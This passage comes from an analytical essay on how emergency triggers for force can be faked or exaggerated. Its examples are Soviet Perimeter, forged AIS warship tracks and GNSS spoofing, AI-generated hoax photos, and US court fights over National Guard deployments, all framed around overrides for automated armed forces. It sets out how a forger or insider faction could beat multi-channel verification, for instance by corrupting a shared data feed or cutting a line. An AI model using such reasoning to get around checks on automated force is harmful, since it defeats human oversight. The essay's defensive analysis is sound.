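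Suppose three independent channels each have a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm on a given day. If any one of them could trigger a response, a force would respond to a false alarm about once every 34 days. If all three had to agree, the daily chance would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is about once every 2,700 years.

That protection depends on the channels having nothing important in common. Let *q* be the chance that a channel raises a false alarm for reasons of its own, and let *c* be the chance of a fault in something they all share, such as the computer that processes their data. The chance that all three raise a false alarm is

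*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³.

With *q* at 1 percent and *c* at one in a thousand, the probability of joint failure is about one in a thousand. A shared fault ten times rarer than an ordinary false alarm makes joint failure a thousand times more likely than it would be if the channels were independent. Adding a fourth channel would barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared fault. NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 both came from shared equipment, much as several AI models can make the same mistake because their training was similar.

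A forger does not have to wait for three accidents to coincide, because he can deceive all the channels on the day he chooses. The protection is then the sum of what it costs to deceive each channel, unless the forger can find a cheaper shared feed:

cost of forgery = the smaller of (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃) and *C*(shared).

If the three channels cost 2, 5 and 10 million dollars to deceive, including bribes and an allowance for the risk of being caught, the forger needs 17 million to deceive them all. Adding a fourth channel that costs 3 million to deceive would raise the total to 20 million, an increase of less than a fifth, even though it would make accidental agreement a hundred times rarer. If all the channels pass through one computer that the forger can corrupt for 1 million, the deception costs 1 million however many sensors there are.

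Deceptions can also fail, so multiplying the probabilities still lowers the risk somewhat. If each of three independent attempts has an 80 percent chance of working, all three will work 51 percent of the time, which is far more often than one in a million. A designer would therefore gain more by protecting or removing a shared feed than by buying another sensor. The cost figures here are invented, and the Cold War alarms provide no real ones, but people have deliberately forged civilian signals such as ships' broadcast positions.

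### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners also feared that a real attack would kill their leaders before they could respond, so they built a system called Perimeter to get launch orders through after such an attack. It used command missiles that could transmit the order to individual missile silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command.

Perimeter depended on an earlier decision by the country's leaders. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. To change that, the leaders had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, probably after a conference call that included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Nobody outside the system knows for certain who had to take part, but Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

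The preliminary command opened the channels for a launch order and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a more detailed description from Wired, in which a high official would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system would then monitor a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If these indicated that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, it would check whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room remained.

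The evidence for these details is uneven. Podvig draws on a book by Valery Yarynich for the conditions that the reserve post had to meet, while the list of sensors comes from journalism. Podvig's interview with Khromov is the source for the designers' safety target, which was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Sources disagree mainly about how much Perimeter could do without people. The National Security Archive described it as semi-automatic, with a few military personnel in a deep bunker who could launch the command missiles once the conditions held, although its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests a machine that would launch the missiles by itself. According to Podvig, Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode that the leaders would have announced to the enemy as a deterrent. The idea did not win enough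 support, and the system never operated that way. It is still unknown how much freedom the reserve post's officers had. It is also unclear whether the system still operates. The National Security Archive wrote that it may have operated until the early 1990s, whereas IEEE Spectrum's headline describes it as supposedly still active.

### Explosions, activation and silence

A nuclear explosion is hard to fake because it shakes the ground, changes the air pressure and spreads radiation all at once. To deceive all three types of sensor in different places, a forger would have to produce matching effects at consistent times, and anyone who could do that physically would be close to setting off a nuclear weapon. Altering the data on their way to the command post might be easier. NORAD's faulty chip filled the screens with false missiles without affecting any sensor. Protection against forgery would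 therefore depend heavily on whether the readings travelled by separate routes.

This condition also has a serious drawback, because the proof arrives only after the bombs have exploded. A government worried about an uprising in its capital might be willing to wait for equally solid evidence, but an uprising has no comparable physical signature. Sensors can detect gunfire or a crowd, but not whether the people involved are trying to overthrow the government.

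Requiring the leaders to activate Perimeter in advance protects mainly against people outside the leadership, who could not send the preliminary command themselves. It protects less well against a faction that includes the leaders or can frighten them. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending the command was not prohibitively high, because the command did not launch anything. A manufactured crisis that fell far short of justifying a nuclear strike might still have persuaded the leaders to activate the system as a precaution.

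Loss of contact is the weakest of the conditions because silence has many possible causes. A command post stops answering if a warhead destroys it, but also if its equipment fails or someone inside cuts the connection. An insider could therefore meet this condition without inventing evidence or making several sensors agree. Test messages like NORAD's can show that a line has gone dead, but not why. The generals in Lamport and colleagues' paper face the same difficulty when a message fails to arrive.

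Losing contact with the General Staff also cuts the reserve post off from the people best placed to expose a false report. If faulty readings suggested a nuclear explosion while the connection still worked, an officer at the post could ask Moscow whether one had occurred. An insider who cut the connection would satisfy Perimeter's condition that contact be lost, and would also remove a way to check another condition, that a nuclear explosion had occurred.

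Perimeter limited this danger by requiring all its conditions to hold at once. If an insider had cut the line on an ordinary day, the reserve post would have had no evidence of explosions and no authority to issue a launch order. Podvig concludes that even if every condition had held, someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before launching. An override that opens whenever one AI model has sent no signal for sixty seconds would have neither protection, and anyone able to disconnect the model could open it.

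## Forged ship positions and generated images

The false alarms in nuclear command were accidents, but people have also fabricated evidence of events that never happened. Someone has added false voyages by real warships to the public record of ship movements, and faked photographs have briefly moved a stock market and stopped trains.

### Two warships off Sevastopol

Large ships must carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course so that other ships can avoid them. Receivers on shore and in orbit pick up these broadcasts, and websites such as MarineTraffic plot them on public maps. Warships are exempt, but many transmit in busy waters.

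Early on 19 June 2021, MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships at the dock in Odesa, roughly 300 km away. According to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, the false track came within two nautical miles of the base.

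Four days later, HMS Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. A false incursion and a real one had appeared on the same public map within a week. An official who distrusted the map after the false incursion might have dismissed the real one.

### How an analyst exposed the tracks

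In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, data analyst Bjorn Bergman reported that the voyage to Sevastopol was one of many false ship tracks. His search began with nine Swedish navy ships that seemed to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic in February 2021. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. In technical details of the AIS messages that maps don't display, Bergman found a pattern that distinguished the false tracks from real ones. He then searched a global database for it. Between August 2020 and July 2021, the pattern appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European.

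Bergman checked that the pattern marked false tracks by comparing tracks that had it with satellite images from the European Space Agency. He had images taken at the right time for 15 ships from seven countries, and none was where its track put it. When the same ships' broadcasts lacked the pattern, every image he checked showed a vessel in the right place. One false track put a 100-metre American survey ship in the North Sea, but a radar image of the location showed only two much smaller fishing trawlers. Other false tracks put the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off the coast of Ireland, but the water there was empty.

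This method is reliable but slow. Radar satellites photograph a given place in Europe about every other day, so a short false voyage can fall between two passes. On 26 November 2020, the destroyer USS Roosevelt appeared to enter Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad, and Bergman found no image to compare with the track. He thought the track was probably false, partly because a real incursion would have made the news. A certifier could not use that argument in the first few minutes, before anyone had time to report an incursion.

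Nobody has publicly established who created the tracks. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian or disputed waters, but two Russian warships also seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. It is also unclear how the false positions got into the data. Todd Humphreys, a navigation expert quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, said it was "easy to gin up a fake AIS signal" and broadcast it around the Black Sea. Bergman suspected a simulator because he had seen simulated positions get into AIS data before. Whoever ran a series of online sailing races had fed the imaginary yachts into a public AIS site, which passed them to other data providers. Anyone who compared two of those providers would have found that they agreed, because both relied on the same input.

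Bergman warned that a false track could be used to justify attacking a ship. He thought HMS Defender's own broadcasts had given it some protection during its real voyage. If the ship had not been broadcasting, a forger could have shown it closer to the shore or manoeuvring threateningly.

### Interference with satellite navigation

A false track for HMS Defender could appear even if the ship's navigation equipment was working correctly. In navigation spoofing, by contrast, someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, so a ship or aircraft calculates the wrong position and broadcasts it as its real one. Jamming drowns out the real signals, leaving the receiver without a position.

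Interference with satellite navigation has become common around the Baltic. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the United Nations aviation agency, reports that interference affected about 7.5 percent of flights over six countries in the region in May 2024 and about 27.4 percent in April 2025. It affected 122,607 flights there in the first four months of 2025. The International Telecommunication Union concluded that measurements had located the source inside Russia. These totals do not separate jamming from spoofing, but the paper describes a single spoofer at Rostov that, over four months, made 293 flights appear to circle the city.

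Aircraft worldwide lost GPS 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The airline association's figures come from aircraft recordings, which do not yet measure spoofing separately. Spoofing in its incident reports rose 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, although part of that rise could come from crews getting better at recognising it. IATA considers military bodies the largest source of deliberate interference. European aviation authorities do not expect the interference to end soon, and EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) aims to contain the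 threat for at least three years while engineers develop sturdier equipment.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) examined the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. It looked for impossible movements, such as a ship crossing land or exceeding 60 knots. It then checked whether nearby ships had jumped at the same time, since a spoofer usually affects every receiver in range and a faulty transmitter affects only one ship. It found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground after a spoofing incident in May 2025 and remained stuck for more than five weeks. The same interference had been present at that spot in January.

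This method would probably have missed the Sevastopol tracks, because those were plausible voyages by individual ships. Spoofing can also be hard to tell from ordinary data errors. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reports that its own detection program flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may not have been spoofing. It also cautions that AIS data alone cannot establish who is responsible.

That uncertainty became more dangerous in 2026, during the fighting between Iran, the United States and Israel. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that interference near the United Arab Emirates in March made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* gives estimates of roughly 1,100 affected ships, some of which appeared at airports or over a nuclear power plant. A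 line of ships heading for a strait in wartime is harder to recognise as an error than a ship on a runway, because it could be real. Whoever ran the transmitter may not have intended this, since interference meant to confuse drones or missiles could also displace ships on a map. On 4 August 2026, JMIC (2026), a centre that advises merchant ships, still described interference in the Gulf as recurring.

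No government is publicly known to have opened fire because of a false ship position. The cases show that people can fake ship positions on a large scale, but not how often military commanders would believe them. A navy can usually check a reported position with its own radar and aircraft, while most users of a public map cannot.

### Pictures that set off a response

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts posted a picture of black smoke beside a building and claimed there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. Some of the accounts had blue check marks, which anyone could buy by then, and one impersonated Bloomberg News. The Russian state broadcaster RT also shared the picture before deleting its post, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023).

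The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reported that one widely followed account posted the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon at 10:06, and that the American stock market had fallen 0.26 percent by 10:10. Punching Up's *A fake burning Pentagon shows AI's potential* (2023) gives a smaller fall of 0.17 percentage points in three minutes. The market soon recovered. Kertscher (2023), in *Fake photo used in claim that the Pentagon was attacked*, found that one Twitter user withdrew the claim after 11 minutes and that local authorities had refuted it within 20 minutes.

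The picture was easy to refute because it showed a rectangular building and a fence that merged into the crowd barriers. Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, also pointed out that nobody else had posted a picture or described seeing the explosion. A real explosion beside the Pentagon would have had many witnesses. A lack of witnesses would be much weaker evidence against a reported attack on a remote radar station, or in a district that soldiers had already closed off.

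The second picture caused a longer interruption. In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England, a photograph on social media appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, but it was undamaged. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Network Rail said the delay had cost taxpayers money but did not give a sum. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's commentary, noted two weeks later that nobody had verified where the image came from. People suspected an AI system had produced it.

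The earthquake was real, which made the damage easier to believe. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said Network Rail had treated the picture like an unconfirmed telephone call from a member of the public. Staff can stop trains while they check the report against drivers' accounts, security cameras and sensors on the structure.

Network Rail's response made sense even though the picture was fake, because stopping trains does far less harm than letting one cross a broken bridge. Releasing armed machines into a city is much harder to undo. A security force could follow the same procedure by first sending an inspector or closing a road when it receives an unconfirmed report, while keeping the machines' weapons locked. An override that released the weapons within 20 minutes could have taken effect before anyone refuted even the Pentagon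 picture.

### What a signature proves

Civil GPS signals usually carry no proof of origin, as Raymaker and colleagues note, so a receiver cannot directly tell a satellite's message from a counterfeit. Authentication adds that proof. In its simplest form, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code called a digital signature from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a forger has changed the message.

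Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, uses a variant of this idea. A satellite sends its navigation message with a code computed from a secret key, then reveals the key shortly afterward so the receiver can check the code. A forger also learns the key, but too late to use it. Galileo's operators sign the starting point of the key sequence, so a forger cannot substitute another sequence.

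This makes it much harder to invent a satellite message but does not stop jamming. A forger may also be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which can mislead a receiver about its position even though every message is authentic.

Authenticated satellite messages would not have prevented the false voyage to Sevastopol either, because the two ships were in Odesa and someone elsewhere created the false reports about them. To block those reports, each ship would have to sign its AIS broadcasts, and the tracking sites would have to reject unsigned ones. Even then, a crew could sign false positions for its own ship. Global Fishing Watch found that in early 2023 four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, and under a signing system those broadcasts could have carried valid signatures.

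Photographs have a similar limit. Some cameras can sign a picture when they take it, along with a record of the device and the time, and editing software can add signed entries for later changes. An inspector can then see whether a picture came from a known camera and how it was edited afterwards. But the camera records whatever is in front of it, which could be a staged scene or another picture on a screen. At Mukden, Japanese officers could have taken an authentic photograph of the railway damage they had caused.

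An absent signature is also weak evidence of forgery, because many devices don't sign pictures and many websites remove the signatures. A passer-by's photograph of real damage to the Lancaster bridge might also have been unsigned, so Network Rail would still have had to send somebody to inspect the bridge.

### Outsiders and the owners of the sensors

When radar data is authenticated, an outside forger has to steal a station's key or take control of its equipment to imitate it. A faction inside the force may already have both. It may command the radar crews, maintain the cameras and decide which recordings reach the certifier. The difficulty of faking several channels can protect against an outsider, but such a faction may only need to give a few orders.

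Signatures could make an insider's false report more convincing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry receives 100 true alarms and ten false ones, eight from outsiders and two from insiders. About 91 percent of its alarms are true. If it starts requiring signatures and they stop all the outsiders, 98 percent of the remaining alarms are true. Officials then have good reason to trust each alarm more, which makes them more likely to believe the two false ones from insiders. AI models that learned to give signed data more weight would have the same problem.

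A signature still makes some insider fraud riskier because it can tie a false reading to a particular device and key. This gives investigators a lead, provided the faction does not also control the records of who used the device and key. Signatures help less when the faction withholds evidence. In the Gulf of Tonkin case, signatures on the six reports in NSA's chronology would not have revealed the 53 it left out unless someone outside the agency had kept a complete list.

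A public webcam in Odesa, witnesses there and European satellites exposed the false warship tracks, and the forger apparently controlled none of them. A faction that seized a capital with an automated force could switch off the street cameras and keep witnesses away, but it would have much more trouble interfering with another country's satellites. Those satellites could show whether a column of tanks was approaching the city, though not who had fired the first shot inside it.

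## United States, 2025 and 2026: courts and the grounds for sending the National Guard

In 2025, President Donald Trump ordered National Guard troops to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago during protests against his immigration policy. The governors of California, Oregon and Illinois objected, and their states sued. Judges had to consider whether violent protests were serious enough to count as a rebellion, which a satellite can't show in the way it can show tanks approaching a city. Because Trump had certified the emergencies himself, the judges also had to decide how closely they could check his account of the facts.

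No court found that anyone had manufactured these crises. The courts considered how serious real disorder must be to meet a trigger condition, and who decides whether it does. A court would have to answer the same questions if a faction exaggerated a threat.

### Three conditions and a militiaman who refused

The National Guard is a part-time military force that state governors normally command. Section 12406 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2024) lets the president take command of Guard troops if any of three conditions holds:

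- A foreign nation has invaded the United States, or there is a danger that one will.
- There is a rebellion against the authority of the federal government, or a danger of one.
- The president is "unable" to enforce federal law with the "regular forces".

The president may call up as many troops as he considers necessary, but the section does not specify who decides whether a condition holds. Trump relied on the second and third conditions. No president had ever used the section over a governor's objection, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*.

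The Supreme Court considered a similar law in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed that case at length in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), its ruling on the Los Angeles deployment. Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to report for duty in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, and his property was seized to pay the fine. Mott argued that the president's call-up had been invalid. The Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether an emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President", and that his decision bound everyone else.

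The justices reasoned that delay in an emergency could endanger the country and that soldiers had to obey promptly. They added that when a law lets somebody use a power "upon his own opinion of certain facts", that person is the only judge of those facts. They admitted that a president could abuse the power, but they expected elections and watchful legislators to prevent it. In 1849 the Court applied the same rule to a domestic conflict, in which two factions each claimed to be the government of Rhode Island.

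An agreement rule would let every AI model judge the emergency for itself before obeying, as Mott claimed he could. The justices feared that militiamen who did this would act too slowly, and designers would add an override for much the same reason. But elections are a weak remedy against a president who can use the automated force to prevent them.

### Los Angeles

According to the federal government, protesters pinned down federal officers at a building in Los Angeles on 6 June 2025, threw lumps of concrete at them and rammed a garage entrance with large wheeled rubbish containers. The government said that protesters in nearby Paramount confronted officers for more than seven hours the next day, and that a thrown object shattered one officer's wrist. Trump called up at least 2,000 Guard members on 7 June, and his defence secretary added another 2,000 on 9 June.

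California did not deny the violence, and its own court papers mentioned Molotov cocktails. It argued that soldiers would inflame the protests and that it needed the troops for other work, such as fighting forest fires. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether these events met a condition in the law.

Judge Charles Breyer heard the case on 12 June and ruled for California the same day. He read "unable" to mean more than facing obstacles or risks while enforcing the law. The Ninth Circuit suspended his order within hours, so it never took effect.

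On 19 June, three Ninth Circuit judges extended the suspension. They rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the call-up at all, reasoning that this would let a president act without evidence. Following *Mott*, however, they decided to accept the president's determination if it was a "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a 'range of honest judgment.'" "Colorable" means having at least some plausible basis. The judges also thought Breyer had read the third condition too strictly. It did not require a president to be completely unable to enforce the law, although minor interference would not be enough. They concluded that the attacks on officers probably met the condition, and did not decide whether there had been a rebellion.

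Both rulings drew criticism. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Rules for Trump on National Guard Deployment*, objected that Breyer had treated potentially deadly attacks, arson and looting as relatively minor. Judge Ronald Gould complained that his Ninth Circuit colleagues had "abdicated" their duty to enforce the limits Congress places on presidents, as Law&Crime reported when the court refused in October to rehear the case.

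Gould's complaint is relevant to exaggerated threats. Under the June standard, a president who overstated real violence could still win if an honest person might have judged it as he did. Judges applying it would be more likely to detect an invented riot than an exaggerated one.

### Portland

In late September, Trump called the city "War ravaged Portland", as quoted in Reason's *Why a Trump Appointee Ruled That His National Guard Deployment in Portland*. On 28 September, his defence secretary called up 200 Oregon Guard members for 60 days to protect an immigration building and its staff. The government argued that its need to bring in other federal forces as backup showed that the usual officers could not cope. Oregon replied that the protests were localised and met none of the three conditions.

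Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the deployment on 4 October. She found that protests in the preceding months had been "small and uneventful", as All Rise News' *Oregon troop deployment blocked by Trump-appointed judge* reported, and called the president's determination "simply untethered to the facts". She rejected the argument that diverting officers to Portland proved the government could not enforce the law. That reasoning, she wrote, would let a president send troops almost anywhere at any time, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump-Appointed Judge In Portland Case*.

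Immergut applied the Ninth Circuit's deferential standard, but she did not think it required her to ignore the facts on the ground. She also wrote that the order was not "conceived in good faith". A court can block a call-up without finding bad faith, because a president may sincerely believe that a condition holds when it does not.

The government then tried to use troops from other states. About 100 California Guard members landed in Oregon early on 5 October, and the government also called up Texas troops to send there. At a hearing that evening, Immergut asked, "Aren't defendants simply circumventing my order?" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Federal judge temporarily blocks Trump administration from sending National Guard troops*, 2025). She barred the government from deploying any federalised Guard troops in Oregon. The government appealed against her first order but not this one, which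 therefore remained in force during the appeal (Immergut, *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Oregon v. Trump* sets out the Ninth Circuit's rulings on the Oregon troops. On 8 October, the court left the troops under federal command but not deployed. On 20 October, a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Trump, finding a colourable basis for his claim that regular forces could not enforce the law. On 28 October, the court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel.

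The ruling of 20 October relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The admission does not show that anyone meant to mislead the court. The deferential standard made the error more dangerous, because judges who only ask whether a claim is plausible have less reason to check the figures behind it.

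Immergut held a three-day trial at the end of October, at which federal officers and local police gave day-by-day accounts of the protests. Talking Points Memo's *After 3-Day Trial, Trump Appointee Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Guard* reported that she found the testimony of Portland's police commanders particularly credible because they had first-hand knowledge of the crowds going back to June. On 7 November she permanently barred the deployment.

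Immergut and the two appeal judges who sided with Trump applied the same standard to the same protests and reached opposite conclusions. Immergut had the advantage of hearing witnesses, including non-federal officers who had watched the crowds themselves. If an automated force had replaced the city police, a judge might be able to question only the people who ran the machines.

### Chicago and the Supreme Court

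Trump also ordered 300 Guard members to the Chicago area on 4 October. The government claimed protesters had "obstructed, threatened, and assaulted" federal officers and damaged an immigration facility in Broadview, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s Deployment of National Guard to Chicago*. Illinois said the very limited circumstances in which a president can override a governor did not exist there.

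A federal judge blocked the deployment on 9 October. The Seventh Circuit, the appeal court for Illinois, let the troops remain under federal command but continued to block their deployment. It found "insufficient evidence" for a deployment even under the Ninth Circuit's deferential standard, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both courts rejected the claim that there was a rebellion or a danger of one, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025).

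When the government appealed, the Supreme Court asked for further arguments about the meaning of "regular forces" in the third condition. On 23 December it ruled against Trump by six votes to three. In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court (2025) held that the term probably refers to the regular military, not to civilian officers. To rely on the third condition, a president would therefore need legal authority to enforce the law with the military, and would have to be unable to enforce it even with the military's help. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it, and the government had not identified any such authority in Illinois.

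This interpretation let the justices avoid deciding how violent the protests had been. They also left open whether courts may review a president's findings, according to Casemine's legal commentary *"Regular Forces" Means the Regular Military*. The order was preliminary, but it undermined the government's argument in all three states.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he saw no reason to reject the president's determination that civilian officers were not enough (Roll Call, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority on a narrower ground, finding no evidence that Trump had ever determined he was unable to enforce the law with the military (Law Dork). Kavanaugh also warned that the majority's reading could lead presidents to use the regular military more often (Talking Points Memo, *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago*).

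The majority made part of the trigger condition a question of law. A report of a riot, however alarming, cannot create legal authority. But a president who fails to meet one law's conditions may be able to use another law.

### The Insurrection Act

Legal scholars quoted by Just Security identified two routes the ruling left open. Trump could claim an inherent constitutional power to deploy regular troops, or invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use regular troops or the Guard. According to Just Security, the majority's reasoning would create new obstacles for both.

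The Insurrection Act has different conditions. One part covers an insurrection against a state's own government and requires a request from that state. Another lets the president act without a request whenever he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Act also authorises troops to enforce the law, which is the authority the government failed to identify in Illinois.

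The word "considers" could make the president's claim harder to challenge. In *Mott*, the justices read a law that depended on the president's opinion as making him the sole judge of the facts. The Ninth Circuit allowed some review of the Los Angeles call-up partly because section 12406 does not make the president the sole judge of whether its conditions are met. If an override applied whenever a leader "considers" that an attack is under way, a court might likewise ask what the leader believed instead of what had happened.

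### The cases in 2026

The troops had left the streets of Los Angeles before the Supreme Court ruled. On 10 December 2025, Breyer again ordered the government to return the California Guard to the governor. In his *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he wrote of the government that "the only check they want is a blank one". Two days later, the Ninth Circuit let his ban on deployment stand, as HeySoCal's *Appellate court upholds order blocking troop deployment in LA* reported.

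On 31 December, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities. He added that federal forces might come back "in a much different and stronger form", according to Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026). The same day, the Ninth Circuit returned the California troops to the governor's command. In February 2026, Chief Judge Murguia (2026) dismissed the Portland appeals at the government's request, leaving Immergut's permanent ban in place.

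The government also asked to drop its Los Angeles appeal, but the judges refused. They were concerned that a party could abandon an appeal to escape an unfavourable precedent, then make the same arguments in a later case, according to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). On 23 October 2026, the three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled against him two to one. The dissenter, Judge Mark Bennett, would have let the government drop the case, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

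The majority defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. The government had relied on broader definitions, which the judges thought would let a president call up troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest. They found that Trump's claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside the "range of honest judgment". They also held that the government had the burden of showing its authority for the call-up.

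The judges were considering the same violence in Los Angeles as when they ruled for Trump, and they still used the phrase "range of honest judgment", but the meaning of the conditions had changed. The Supreme Court had narrowed the third condition, on which they had relied in 2025, so they now had to decide what counted as a rebellion. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026) welcomed both the restrictive definition of rebellion and the limited deference to the president in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*. A precise definition makes exaggeration harder even when judges defer on the facts, because a president has to claim something more specific than serious disorder.

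### How far judges should defer

Judges who defer to a president can point out that he must act quickly, may have secret intelligence, and can speak directly to commanders. A judge who wrongly blocks a deployment may leave officers exposed to further attacks. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a bad decision, while federal judges are not elected.

One argument for closer judicial review is that the conditions Congress wrote into the law do little to restrain a president if he can satisfy them simply by declaring that they hold. Another is that the states lose control of their own troops while the dispute continues. Judge Jay Bybee, in a statement published by the Ninth Circuit (2025), urged his colleagues to reconsider their deferential standard because the Constitution's framers had been concerned about federal intervention in the states.

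The argument from speed is strongest before troops move and weakens once a planned 60-day deployment has begun, because the initial response has already happened and a judge can review the reasons for continuing it.

Immergut's order of 16 October 2025 in the Portland case is also a partial answer to the argument from secrecy. It limited confidential material to lawyers and approved experts and allowed her to examine classified evidence in private, without the other side present. This protects secrets, but if the classified evidence were misleading, nobody in the room would have a reason to challenge it.

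### Days in court and minutes in the field

Trial judges ruled against all three deployments within a week. Their orders kept troops off the streets in Portland and Chicago, but in Los Angeles an appeals court suspended the order, so no ruling took effect for six months.

| City | Call-up | First effective ban on deployment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 7 June 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 188 days |
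| Portland | 28 September 2025 | 4 October 2025 | 6 days |
| Chicago | 4 October 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 5 days |

The bans did not immediately end federal control. Oregon's governor complained in January 2026 that her state's troops had spent more than 100 days "in limbo", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Hundreds of federalized National Guard members demobilized in Oregon, Illinois and California* (2026).

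If an automated force could seize a city's government buildings in 20 minutes, even the five-day delay in Chicago would be 360 times as long as the seizure, and a court would act too late to stop it. The court could still order the machines back to their depots, but it could not undo any deaths they had caused. If the machines had also detained the judges or blocked the legislature, as Yoon's troops tried to do in Seoul, there might be no ruling at all.

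A court order also depends on somebody carrying it out. After Immergut's first order, nine Oregon Guard members remained at the immigration building until their shift ended at midnight. Government lawyers' explanations to her included the time it took to pass the message to people on the ground. OPB's *Federal judge permanently blocks Trump from deploying National Guard to Portland* (2025) reported that she was "deeply troubled" by the government's conduct. Engineers could build machines that stop as soon as they receive a signed court order. But if the order had to pass through the force's own commanders, a faction among them could withhold it.

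In Oregon and Illinois, appeal courts temporarily let the president keep command of the troops but not deploy them while the cases continued. An automated force could likewise prepare its machines and move them, with their weapons locked, to a depot near the city while a judge heard from both sides. Waiting a few days might do little harm during protests that had already lasted for months. But if a real attack would be over in 20 minutes, a judge could review the decision to deploy only after the attack had ended.

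## Emergency exceptions in United States policy on autonomous weapons and military AI

The law on the National Guard limits when a president may send troops. A separate Defense Department policy governs which automated weapons the American military may build and use, and it also has an emergency exception. Because the department wrote the policy, it can waive parts of it without asking a court, a governor or Congress.

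### The senior review and its waiver

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

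Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They look at how engineers tested the weapon, how it avoids attacking the wrong target, and whether it stays within set limits of time and place. Other weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base by shooting down incoming missiles.

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review, except for the legal part, in cases of "urgent military need". Lawyers must still decide whether the weapon is lawful, and the directive's separate requirement for realistic testing still applies, but the senior officials no longer have to check the results. The lawyers don't assess the claim of urgency as part of their review, since a weapon can be lawful even if the emergency used to rush it into service is false.

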